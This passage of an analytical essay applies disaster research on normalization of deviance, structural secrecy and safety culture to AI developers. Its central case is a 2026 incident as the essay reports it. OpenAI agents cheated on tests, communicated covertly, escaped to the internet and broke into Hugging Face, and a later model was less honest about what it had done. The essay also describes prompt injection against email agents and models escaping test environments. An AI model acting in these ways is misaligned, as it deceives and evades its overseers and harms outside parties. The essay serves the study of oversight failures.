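These results are fairly consistent, but Dillon and Tinsley worked on all of the studies, and people may choose differently in a described scenario than in a real emergency. PreventionWeb describes a field study of people in South Carolina who evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Their unnecessary evacuation had only a minor influence on whether they left when Hurricane Fran approached. Bertha was more a false alarm than a lucky escape for them, but the finding suggests that people facing a real storm consider more than how the last one turned out.

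The experiments also cover only part of Vaughan's theory. They show that a near miss can falsely reassure one person. At NASA, a group turned such judgements into official precedents, so members who wanted to stop had to argue against their own earlier conclusions.

### Applying the theory to AI developers

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues published what they believe is the first sustained attempt to apply this theory to the leading AI developers. They identify four mechanisms in earlier research on disasters and argue that all four are now at work in AI companies. For each, however, there is another possible reading of the evidence:

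| Mechanism | Evidence that Barkett and colleagues give | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure: the push to deliver quickly makes safety work look like an obstacle | Companies and states compete, and people who urge caution have to prove their case | Pressure does not always win, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 |
| False assurance from past success: people treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence that a model is safe | Uneventful use is real evidence if the next model is similar enough |
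| Structural secrecy: the division of labour keeps warnings from those who decide | Safety researchers have left, saying that their companies put products first | Leaders may have heard the researchers and disagreed with them |
| Erosion of independent oversight: regulators come to trust the companies they should check | Developers write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests | AI never had strong outside oversight, so there was little to erode |

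The fourth mechanism fits AI least well, because AI developers never had a regulator with as much power as Boeing's. Weak oversight may still make their decisions less safe, but that alone does not show that standards have declined.

False assurance is a more convincing parallel. Each release without a catastrophe can make it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model, even though that model is more capable. Barkett and colleagues want developers to treat earlier releases as precedent rather than proof, and to produce new evidence of safety for every generation. They also recommend releasing models in stages and requiring positive evidence of safety before each new stage. If releases instead expanded unless someone showed they were dangerous, a cautious employee would be in the same position as Thiokol's engineers.

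Barkett and colleagues also cite a 2023 review of 33 studies, in which Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues found consistent evidence of these dynamics in all five industries covered (oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail). The problem is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to NASA. The review is weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because researchers who study the normalization of deviance are likely to choose places where they expect to find it.

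The main weakness of the argument about AI is that it only describes conditions in which standards could slip. Vaughan could follow one component through years of decisions and show how the damage considered acceptable grew, but Barkett and colleagues have no comparable history from inside an AI developer. They acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that researchers' departures and changes in safety policies could also come from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions.

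*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger, who writes about AI security. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let language models take important actions even though the models do not follow instructions consistently. The danger is greatest when someone is trying to manipulate the model, for example through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the model will read.

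Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle its email, with an employee approving every message before the agent sends it. After several hundred messages without a problem, the employee starts to skim them, and later the company drops the approval step because "it worked last time". If nobody has attacked the agent, those messages are not evidence of how it would respond to an attack. The 3/n bound (the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure) doesn't apply to attacks either, because it assumes messages are sampled at random and an attacker chooses them deliberately.

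Rehberger's example is more concrete than the broader theory. The original standard was that a person would check the agent's actions, and a company could measure how often someone still does. Checking less often can be reasonable if tests, including deliberate attacks, show that the agent has become more reliable, but it is a departure from the standard if the only new evidence is that nothing has gone wrong so far.

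Willison's summary describes deviance as ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards. Many people now use the term this way, but Vaughan found that staff at NASA followed the rules while the boosters departed from their predicted performance. A company that looks only for broken rules could therefore miss a process like the one that led to Challenger.

### Learning or drift

Hindsight bias is a serious problem for the theory, because someone who knows a disaster happened can usually find earlier warnings and conclude that people had become used to them. Barkett and colleagues accept that the full evidence for their theory is available only after the failure it predicts.

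Vaughan reduces this problem by using documents from the time, which show what the engineers believed before the accident and why each decision seemed reasonable. But she chose a case that had ended in disaster, so her study does not show how often such changes end badly.

AI developers also have no clear standard to deviate from. Engineers can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but developers often have no agreed way to tell whether a strange response from a language model is a warning or normal behaviour. Barkett and colleagues argue that without mature standards, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. This may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any common practice could count as deviance that people have stopped noticing.

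The shuttle was also new, and its engineers had to develop many rules as they went along. Vaughan could still compare their later decisions with their earlier predictions. AI developers' own predictions, test limits and rules for staff, such as OpenAI's limits on its agents' internet access, provide a similar baseline.

A stronger objection is that organisations have to tolerate some faults. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and NASA could not have stopped flying whenever one behaved unexpectedly. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, operators handled many small anomalies informally because they could not treat each one as a crisis. Barkett and colleagues see this informal handling as the source of the trouble, since the operators rarely reported or analysed the anomalies. But if the plant's staff had investigated every anomaly equally thoroughly,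 they might have had no time for the ones that mattered.

Accepting a fault can also be the right response to new knowledge. An engineer may discover that a part needs less protection than its designers thought, or that an alarm goes off for harmless reasons. Discoveries like these can justify accepting a fault, but the fact that it hasn't yet caused an accident is not enough.

A safety standard can drift when staff use the good outcome of one exception to justify the next. For example, a developer might have a rule that staff must stop a test if an AI agent reaches the internet. In March an agent does so, and they stop the test. In May another agent downloads some software, and they let the test continue because the download seems harmless. In July an agent contacts an unknown website, and they let that test continue because the May test ended well.

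Suppose instead that in May they investigate and find that agents can reach only one approved site. They write an exception for that site, and in July they stop the test because the agent has gone beyond the exception. They have loosened the original rule, but they still have a limit and a reason for it.

AI developers know much more about these dangers than NASA did before Challenger. They employ safety teams, and several warn publicly about the risks of their own products. This should help, but NASA's later history suggests that awareness may not be enough. In 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book came out, the shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Vaughan served on the investigation board, and Columbia Magazine describes a NASA lunch at which one woman told her in tears, "I can't believe we did this again." The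 board's findings were similar to those on Challenger.

### Records that would show drift

Researchers could look for drift before an accident happens by using records in which developers write down what they expect before a test, what then happens, whether they accept it and why. Drift would appear as a series of exceptions in which staff give milder labels to similar or worse events, change limits after a model has exceeded them, and increasingly cite earlier exceptions as reasons. If developers are learning, the records should show new tests, specific causes and some cases where they tighten a limit or refuse an exception.

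Such records would be more informative than the public revisions of safety policies, because they would include the evidence staff had at the time of each decision. Barkett and colleagues also suggest comparing the accounts of former employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. Several of these accounts describe standards weakening as releases caused no visible harm. But all three worked at OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other developers.

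BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies during NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. The study found that when NASA's leaders stressed safety and the importance of a project, NASA was more likely to recognise near misses instead of treating them as successes.

This finding also shows how such records can mislead. If staff stop recognising near misses, reports will fall just as the organisation becomes less careful, and managers may take this as a sign of progress. Researchers therefore need a count that does not depend on what staff choose to report. AI developers already keep automatic logs of what agents do, which could provide one. An outside evaluator could take a random sample of old logs, remove the original labels, and ask reviewers to apply the rules the developer had in force a year earlier. If the reviewers flag many events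 that staff had passed as normal, and the developer has no tests to justify the change, its standards have probably drifted. The evaluator could run the same check at developers that have never had a serious accident.

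## How warnings fail to reach the people who decide

Even when staff take a danger seriously and record it accurately, the people who decide whether to continue may never hear about it. Vaughan called this structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from decision-makers although nobody is hiding it. The presidential commission on Challenger found that the officials with the final say over the launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had first advised against it. The engineers had told their own managers and NASA's booster managers, who treated the question as settled at their level.

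One reason warnings fail is that each specialist sees only part of the evidence. Suppose there is normally a 2% chance that the AI agents in a test have escaped their restrictions, and a manager would stop the test if the chance were at least 20%. Three teams each notice something odd that is five times as likely if the agents have escaped as if they haven't. A team that knows only its own finding should put the chance at about 9%, so none of them asks for a stop. Someone who heard all three reports would put it at 72%, provided the three signs were independent.

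Even an executive who receives every report will rely on summaries, and people tend to leave out doubts when they summarise for the level above. For example, an engineer might write that a repair seems to work, but that nobody knows why the fault appeared. The engineer's manager then reports a successful repair with one open question, and the next summary mentions only the repair. If a caveat has to pass through four people who each keep it 70% of the time, it reaches the executive about one time in four.

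Teams also judge a warning sign by how it affects their own task. When an AI agent gets into a system it shouldn't have been able to reach, a security team finds the gap and closes it. The researchers running the test ask whether its results are still valid. Alignment specialists, who try to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, ask why the agent tried to get in. Each team can do its job properly without anyone asking whether the work should continue.

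### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which should have been working alone and offline, left each other messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on a test. Several groups of staff saw part of this, according to OpenAI's technical report:

| Date | Who noticed | What they found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
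| Late May | An internal team | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents on the internet against the rules | OpenAI has not said |
| June 27 | Responders to a security alert | Agents using the message board and moving through the network during a hacking test | Staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Responders to an outage | A takeover of an internal service, with administrator's rights | They repaired the service, and testing resumed on July 7 |
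| July 19 | Responders to another security alert | Unusual activity involving internal credentials | They stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI has not named the team that noticed the agents in late May, or said how worried its members were or whom they told. Much of the activity came from training runs for research models that the company did not plan to release, so stopping those runs would have interrupted experiments without directly delaying a product.

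The warning might have been most useful to the people in charge of training. OpenAI later found that complex cheating and serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the break-in. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. If the people in charge had known in May, they might have corrected the training before the model learned more of the same behaviour.

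Signs were also visible outside the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and were testing the site as early as May 13. He said that because OpenAI didn't notice, it missed a chance to prevent the July attack. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May 13 event, but the researchers thought the activity went beyond what it had described. They found no evidence that the early probing led to a breach, and hindsight may make it seem more important than it was.

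On June 27, the responders already knew about the message board. The May team could have told them that agents had also been getting onto the internet, which would have made the activity harder to dismiss as an internal matter. OpenAI has not said whether the responders knew about the internet access.

Tracing the alert to a hacking test may have reassured them, because people expect agents in such a test to probe computers. But the agents' task was to attack the test's targets, which did not include OpenAI's own network.

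It is also unclear who could have stopped the test. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" against the need to stop, without saying whom they advised or who decided. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that, according to employees, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Nothing published so far shows whether either man heard about the alert.

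Stopping would have wasted some computing time and delayed the results. The drawbacks may have seemed greater to the staff, because executives had answered earlier emails about poor monitoring by insisting that tests move quickly, as Frenkel and colleagues also reported.

**July 5 to 7.** The response to the outage is the clearest case of structural secrecy. Eight days after one group of responders identified the message board, the leaders handling the next incident did not know about it or what the agents' communication meant. The information only had to get from the people who handled one alert to those in charge of the next.

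Much of the response was good security work. The responders took the service offline the same day, preserved its storage, closed the gaps they knew about and told the supplier about the flaw. But they treated the agents' access as a software fault. The agents had been looking for a way out because some of their tasks were impossible to complete honestly, and they could look for another. Rebuilding the service also cleared the message board, which removed the most visible sign of a wider problem from the live system just before testing resumed.

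The tests had already stopped, so delaying the restart would have caused little disruption. A few more days would have given staff time to ask what the agents had been doing. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart. The agents reached the internet again on July 8, and the break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert on July 19 also seemed unrelated at first. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

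Even then, stopping the work took time. OpenAI's staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but on July 29 they found another version still running. This suggests nobody had a complete list of where the models were in use.

### What a pause was worth

Stopping early would have been far less disruptive than what followed. OpenAI later stopped all work on the research model, moved staff to security and safety, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It said these measures caused significant costs and delays. If a two-day pause in June could have prevented a 60-day delay, the pause would have been worthwhile for OpenAI's own time alone as long as the chance of such a delay was above 1 in 30. Counting the damage to Hugging Face would lower that threshold.

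This calculation is easy once an alert is known to have mattered. If similar alerts arrived every week and nearly all were harmless, pausing for two days each time would stop testing for 104 days a year. OpenAI has not said how many such alerts its staff received, so outsiders can't tell whether the one on June 27 should have stood out. A shorter pause to find out which teams had seen something similar would have delayed testing much less, even if most alerts were false.

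### What OpenAI has left unexplained

OpenAI has established the order of events and what some of its staff knew, but it has said much less about their reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report did not include any OpenAI employee's reasoning. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the staff on call thought the agents were harmless, doubted that they had the authority to stop the test, or expected someone else to object.

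On the same day in August, OpenAI wrote in the technical report that the early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response and in a blog post that they "should" have. By writing "should", OpenAI came closer to admitting that staff knew enough to act.

OpenAI promised to keep reviewing how it had handled the warnings. In July, it had said that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the wider review of the incident (OpenAI, 2026). By early December 2026, OpenAI had announced new procedures, but it does not appear to have published any findings about why staff acted as they did.

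One reason OpenAI has given is that the problem crossed the usual boundaries between teams. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, the company first saw the incident mainly as a security matter and only later understood that it came from models using unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. Its new plan will specify which safety and security teams must take part in a response, which addresses the failure of July 5 quite directly.

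But structural secrecy may not explain every step. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Better communication might have helped if leaders missed the signs because nobody told them, but if they knew and carried on, the problem was their judgement or priorities.

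The allegations are untested. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The evidence for structural secrecy on July 5 is fairly strong, but it comes from OpenAI, and admitting ignorance is usually less damaging than admitting indifference. OpenAI also had legal reasons to choose its words carefully, because Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it in the week it published the technical report (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). For June 27, poor judgement is at least as plausible an explanation as missing information, because the responders had found the message board themselves.

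OpenAI has since made it easier to stop work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system called Control Room that can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. It would have helped in late July, when staff were still finding models to shut down, but less so on June 27, when the staff on call advised against stopping.

The new requirement that every research job using agents have an approved safety case may do more to bring scattered information together. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of the work. To write a good one, someone has to collect what different teams know before the work begins. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges how hard it would be to make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case could also become another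 summary that leaves out doubts as it is passed up the organisation, particularly if the people who approve it never see the raw alerts.

### The outside investigation

METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how its staff had responded. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigation officially covered June 26 to July 13, a longer period than Forlini reported, though nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The advice of June 27 was therefore outside the investigation's scope, even though it was given during that period.

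The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test. Everything else was out of scope, including the events of May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

Three people, two from METR and one from Redwood, investigated for six days over three visits. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the investigators' understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" at this point. Capable investigators had formed a misleading picture from partial data, much as a team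 inside a company can.

The investigators could not read everything, because most transcripts were extremely long and the agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack, to find and summarise the important passages. METR reports that the model made errors that the team did not notice for some time. In one case, it summarised a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious or deceptive. AI summaries can therefore soften a warning just as human ones can, and developers increasingly depend on them to monitor their models.

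The investigators also could not query the research model that had led the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either. The company could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that not wanting to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

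Jackson and Ford gave OpenAI credit for inviting respected researchers, but objected that a company with so much at stake had chosen both the investigators and what they could see. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to deal with gaps in the evidence, and they praised its staff for their openness. The objection is still sound, because the company could have chosen to give them less access.

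METR has called for deeper investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes proposals to search training data for similar behaviour and to test the effect of removing parts of it. These methods would help explain why the models acted that way. To explain why people let the test continue, investigators would need the records of each alert, messages between teams and interviews in which on-call staff could speak without fear of losing their jobs.

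In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to ITPro, one of them, Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will receive records of behaviour that OpenAI's systems flagged and of the interventions that followed. These records could show what staff do with warnings, but Apollo's main task is to assess the models and the safeguards.

### Separate safety teams

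A company can try to prevent structural secrecy by making one team responsible for understanding the risks as a whole. OpenAI's Preparedness team had part of this role, since it assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, days after disclosing the Hugging Face incident.

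An OpenAI spokesperson denied this in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different senior staff are now responsible for different risks, but the accounts differ on whether this arrangement still amounts to a team.

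TNW argued that no single team could now see all the risks together, and that people within the teams shipping the product decided whether a model was too dangerous. OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety groups, and its previous head of safety had left in July. Safety staff inside a product team may also share the team's rewards for launching, whereas members of a separate group would not.

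Brockman defended the change as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. There is a reasonable case for this, because safety staff who work with developers can see problems early and understand what an odd result means. A central team may hear about a problem only when someone writes a report, and other teams may no longer feel responsible for the warnings they send it.

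The Hugging Face incident does not settle the argument. The Preparedness team was still a separate group throughout May, June and most of July, but that was not enough to prevent the break-in. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the team about the message board. Working close to the models was not enough either, because staff who were close enough to notice the agents in May did not get their warning to the leaders who needed it in July.

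OpenAI slowed work on its next model in August, after the reorganisation, which shows that the company could still act on a warning. But this is weak evidence that the new structure worked, because the company was under intense public scrutiny by then and did not say who had made the decision.

The two approaches can fail at different stages. Suppose, for illustration, that staff inside a product team notice 80% of serious dangers but press for a stop in only 40% of those cases, while a separate team notices 40% and presses for a stop in 80% of those cases. Either way, only 32% of the dangers lead to a demand to stop. If the staff inside the product team had to report everything they noticed to the separate team, which then decided whether to press for a stop, the figure would be 64%, provided the separate team had enough people to handle the extra reports. This is why a company might want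 safety staff in both places, with a duty to share what they find.

The new structure OpenAI describes could allow such an arrangement, since the leaders for each risk report to Jain. Much depends on whether Jain hears about every serious alert, including those another team thinks it has explained, and whether Jain can stop a test without the agreement of those running it.

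## Safety culture as a cause

An organisation's safety culture is its shared beliefs and habits about how much safety counts when it conflicts with other goals. Staff with the authority to stop a test, for example, might not use it because they expect colleagues to think they overreacted.

In theory, culture matters most when the rules conflict or don't cover a situation. Suppose two companies require engineers to report serious anomalies but don't define "serious", and in both a manager wants results by Friday. At one company, an engineer who sees something odd reports it because colleagues always do and nobody has suffered for it, while at the other the engineer waits for proof.

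### From Chernobyl to staff surveys

The term "safety culture" spread after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it that year in its first report on the accident. In 1991 the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals that make nuclear safety an overriding priority.

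The group at first blamed the accident largely on the operators. In 1992 it gave more weight to the reactor's design and accepted that some of the supposed violations had broken no rule in force at the time. It also found a poor safety culture well beyond the plant, including among designers and regulators. This revision may explain why Reason describes the operators so differently from Kroll and colleagues. The group kept its diagnosis of poor culture even after changing its mind about who had done what, which shows how adaptable the idea is.

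Beliefs that people take for granted are hard to observe, so researchers usually measure safety climate instead. Safety climate is what employees currently think their managers really want when safety competes with speed or output. The psychologist Dov Zohar published an early and influential questionnaire in 1980, based on workers in 20 Israeli factories. Employees answer questions such as whether managers fix hazards promptly or overlook shortcuts when work is behind schedule, and researchers average the answers across a team or site. A new manager can change the climate within months, while culture usually means something deeper that changes more slowly.

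### Climate scores and accidents

Workplaces with better safety climate scores tend to have fewer injuries, but the link is modest. Beus, Payne and colleagues pooled earlier studies in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010). In studies that measured safety climate first and injuries afterwards, the correlation was about −0.24, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect negative one. When the injuries came before the climate measurement, it was about −0.29.

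A correlation of −0.24 means that climate scores account for about 6% of the variation in injuries. If we split workplaces at the median score, roughly 58% of the lower-scoring half would have more injuries than the median workplace, compared with 42% of the higher-scoring half.

The order of measurement matters because accidents change people's opinions. Workers who have just seen a colleague hurt may decide that their managers don't care about safety. A survey taken after the accident would then link a poor climate to injuries even if the climate had caused none of them. Sharon Clarke's earlier meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance* (2006), found a reliable link to accidents across studies only when researchers had measured climate first.

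Even then, climate may not be the cause, since an understaffed factory can have both unhappy workers and frequent injuries. An experiment in Zohar's *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002) gives better evidence. Some supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety with their workers, and their own managers made clear that safety came first. These supervisors began to discuss safety more often, while those in the control groups did not. Minor injuries fell, and earplug use and climate scores rose.

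Most of this research counts ordinary injuries, which may be only weakly related to rare disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. The accidents that AI developers most need to prevent are also rare and complex, so safety climate scores may predict them less well than they predict factory injuries.

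### Robinson's case against OpenAI

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI, argued in The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*.

Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems in steps and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. The essay argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. If a company relies on failures to learn what to fix, failures will continue. Robinson said in an interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that the method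 had worked well for chatbots, but that agents acting in the world needed far more rigour and redundancy.

This argument can hold even if safeguards improve. Suppose each generation of models fails 30% less often than the one before, but each failure does twice as much harm. After five generations, failures are only about a sixth as common, but the expected harm is more than five times as large. If a failure is permanent, such as a model that nobody can shut down, the company cannot apply what it learned. Robinson thought this particular danger was probably still some way off.

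Robinson blamed the practice on a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The people who built OpenAI had succeeded through extreme confidence, so humility did not come naturally to them. People Matters quotes him as saying that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws". He decided that changing the company from inside was next to impossible at the speed it was moving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

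When Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in May 2024, he complained that safety culture had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Altman told The New Yorker that "my vibes don't really fit" with much traditional work on AI safety (The Decoder, *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*).

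Robinson's account is valuable because he saw 12 launches from the inside. But people who resign in protest may not be typical, and Altman's remark about his temperament doesn't show how staff respond to warnings.

The incidents that Robinson cites are also hard to interpret. They include a model that got around limits on its internet access, a "kill switch" that failed to stop an agent, and the attack on Hugging Face. But Asianet Newsable reports that a model from Anthropic, which has a more cautious reputation, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. Either the two companies share the cultural problem, or much of the trouble comes from competition and how hard the models are to control.

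### The defence of iterative deployment

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It did both in 2026. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by Mowshowitz, quotes The Wall Street Journal's report on why OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and continued tasks without asking for permission.

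This is evidence that OpenAI does not always rush to the next launch. But the previous model was less than a month old, so skipping a version set the company back less than it would have a few years earlier.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, makes the general case for iterative deployment. OpenAI once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so extreme caution with weaker models seemed like useful practice, and it held back GPT-2 at first for this reason. It now expects steady progress through a series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

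The argument depends on each model resembling the one before it. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" and says it may limit a riskier model to trusted users or controlled settings.

OpenAI defended the doctrine on July 20, 2026, the day its responders discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It cited the model whose failures had come to light only through limited use by staff. The company had built new safeguards and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. The case is good evidence that a small, closely watched release can reveal problems with little harm, but weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch a kind of failure nobody had seen before.

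That break-in happened during research, before any release. A developer can release its products cautiously and still learn by trial and error in its training runs and tests, which may also harm outsiders. Robinson's criticism covers both research and release, but OpenAI's doctrine is mainly about release.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had a different objection to the doctrine. He thought it subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). If so, the doctrine puts the burden of proof on those who want to wait. OpenAI's managers did the same when testers had doubts about the flattering version of ChatGPT.

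The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, rejected the doctrine more completely. OpenAI treats uncertainty as a reason to learn from use. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that a decent chance of extinction is a reason to wait until someone knows how to avoid it. OpenAI and MIRI differ less in logic than in how bad they expect the mistakes to be. Trial and error is sensible for correcting a chatbot's tone but indefensible for finding out whether a system could kill everyone. Agents that can break into other companies' computers fall somewhere between these cases.

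### Running AI developers like nuclear plants

Robinson wants AI developers to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. For example, if a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box before a flight, other checks should prevent an accident.

Sociologists and psychologists have studied how some organisations do dangerous work with very few disasters. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. They called these high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described five shared habits in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001):

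- Staff treat small faults as possible signs of a larger problem.
- They distrust simple explanations.
- Managers keep close track of what is happening on the front line.
- Everyone prepares to contain errors, on the assumption that some will occur.
- In an emergency, the person who knows most makes the decision, whatever their rank.

In a well-known example from this research, a sailor on an aircraft carrier reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until they found the tool, and the next day the sailor's superiors commended him in front of the crew. By that standard, OpenAI's staff would have stopped the test on June 27 before discussing the alert, and nobody would have blamed them for a false alarm.

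La Porte and Paula Consolini noted in 1991 that such organisations avoid learning by trial and error where the first serious error could also be the last. This supports Robinson's view. But the carrier's crew knew what a loose tool could do to an engine. AI developers often can't tell which strange behaviour matters, so they would have to either stop for nearly everything or guess.

Carrier crews also repeat the same operations thousands of times, and a reactor may run for decades with the same basic design. Leading AI models change every few months or more often, so staff have little time to learn how one model fails before they start working with another.

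Extra layers of protection may also help less. Unlike a tired mechanic, a capable agent may search for a way past the next inspector, and one method might defeat several safeguards. Robinson raised this problem in the interview when he asked what would happen if AI became better at escaping a sealed environment than people were at keeping it in. He therefore also calls for new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

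Aviation is used as an argument against trial and error, even though the industry itself learned partly that way. Many of its precautions followed fatal accidents, and Kroll and colleagues quote an industry saying that checklists "are written in blood" for this reason. AI developers can borrow those lessons without repeating the accidents, but only where the hazards are similar.

OpenAI claimed in early 2025 to have borrowed layered defences from aerospace and nuclear power, but those defences did not stop its agents in 2026. Its later changes are closer to what a nuclear plant does. By November that year, it was training its leading models without live internet access, having its strongest models constantly try to break out of its systems, and requiring a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

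Some habits of high-reliability organisations should transfer even when nobody understands the hazard well. Managers can give any member of staff the right to pause a test, and can thank people for false alarms. Kroll and colleagues want companies to reward "curmudgeons", people who criticise almost everything. However, such habits may be harder to keep up in a commercial race, because a company that pauses a test could lose customers to a rival, a risk that an aircraft carrier doesn't face when its crew stops to look for a lost tool.

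### Silbey's objection

The sociologist Susan Silbey criticised the idea of safety culture in *Taming Prometheus* (2009). She argued that much writing on the subject reduces it to the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, often those with the least authority, and neglects inequalities of power and conflicts of interest inside the organisation. For example, if managers halve the time for testing and staff then miss a fault, a report on poor safety culture might recommend training the staff, which would be easier for the managers than restoring the time.

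Explaining accidents by culture can also be circular. Investigators may infer a poor culture from an accident and then use that culture to explain it. Most organisations have some careless habits that an investigator could find after the fact. For example, US investigators partly blamed Uber's safety culture for a fatal crash in 2018. That diagnosis is informative only if they could have made it without knowing about the crash.

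Robinson largely avoids blaming junior staff, since he criticises the confidence of the people who built the company and wants governments to expect companies to build in redundancy. His argument is more vulnerable to the charge of circularity, because he uses OpenAI's failures as evidence of the culture that is supposed to explain them. Launch dates and budgets could also explain much of what he describes. If OpenAI gave its safety staff twice as much time and they became careful at once, the cause would have been the schedule rather than the culture.

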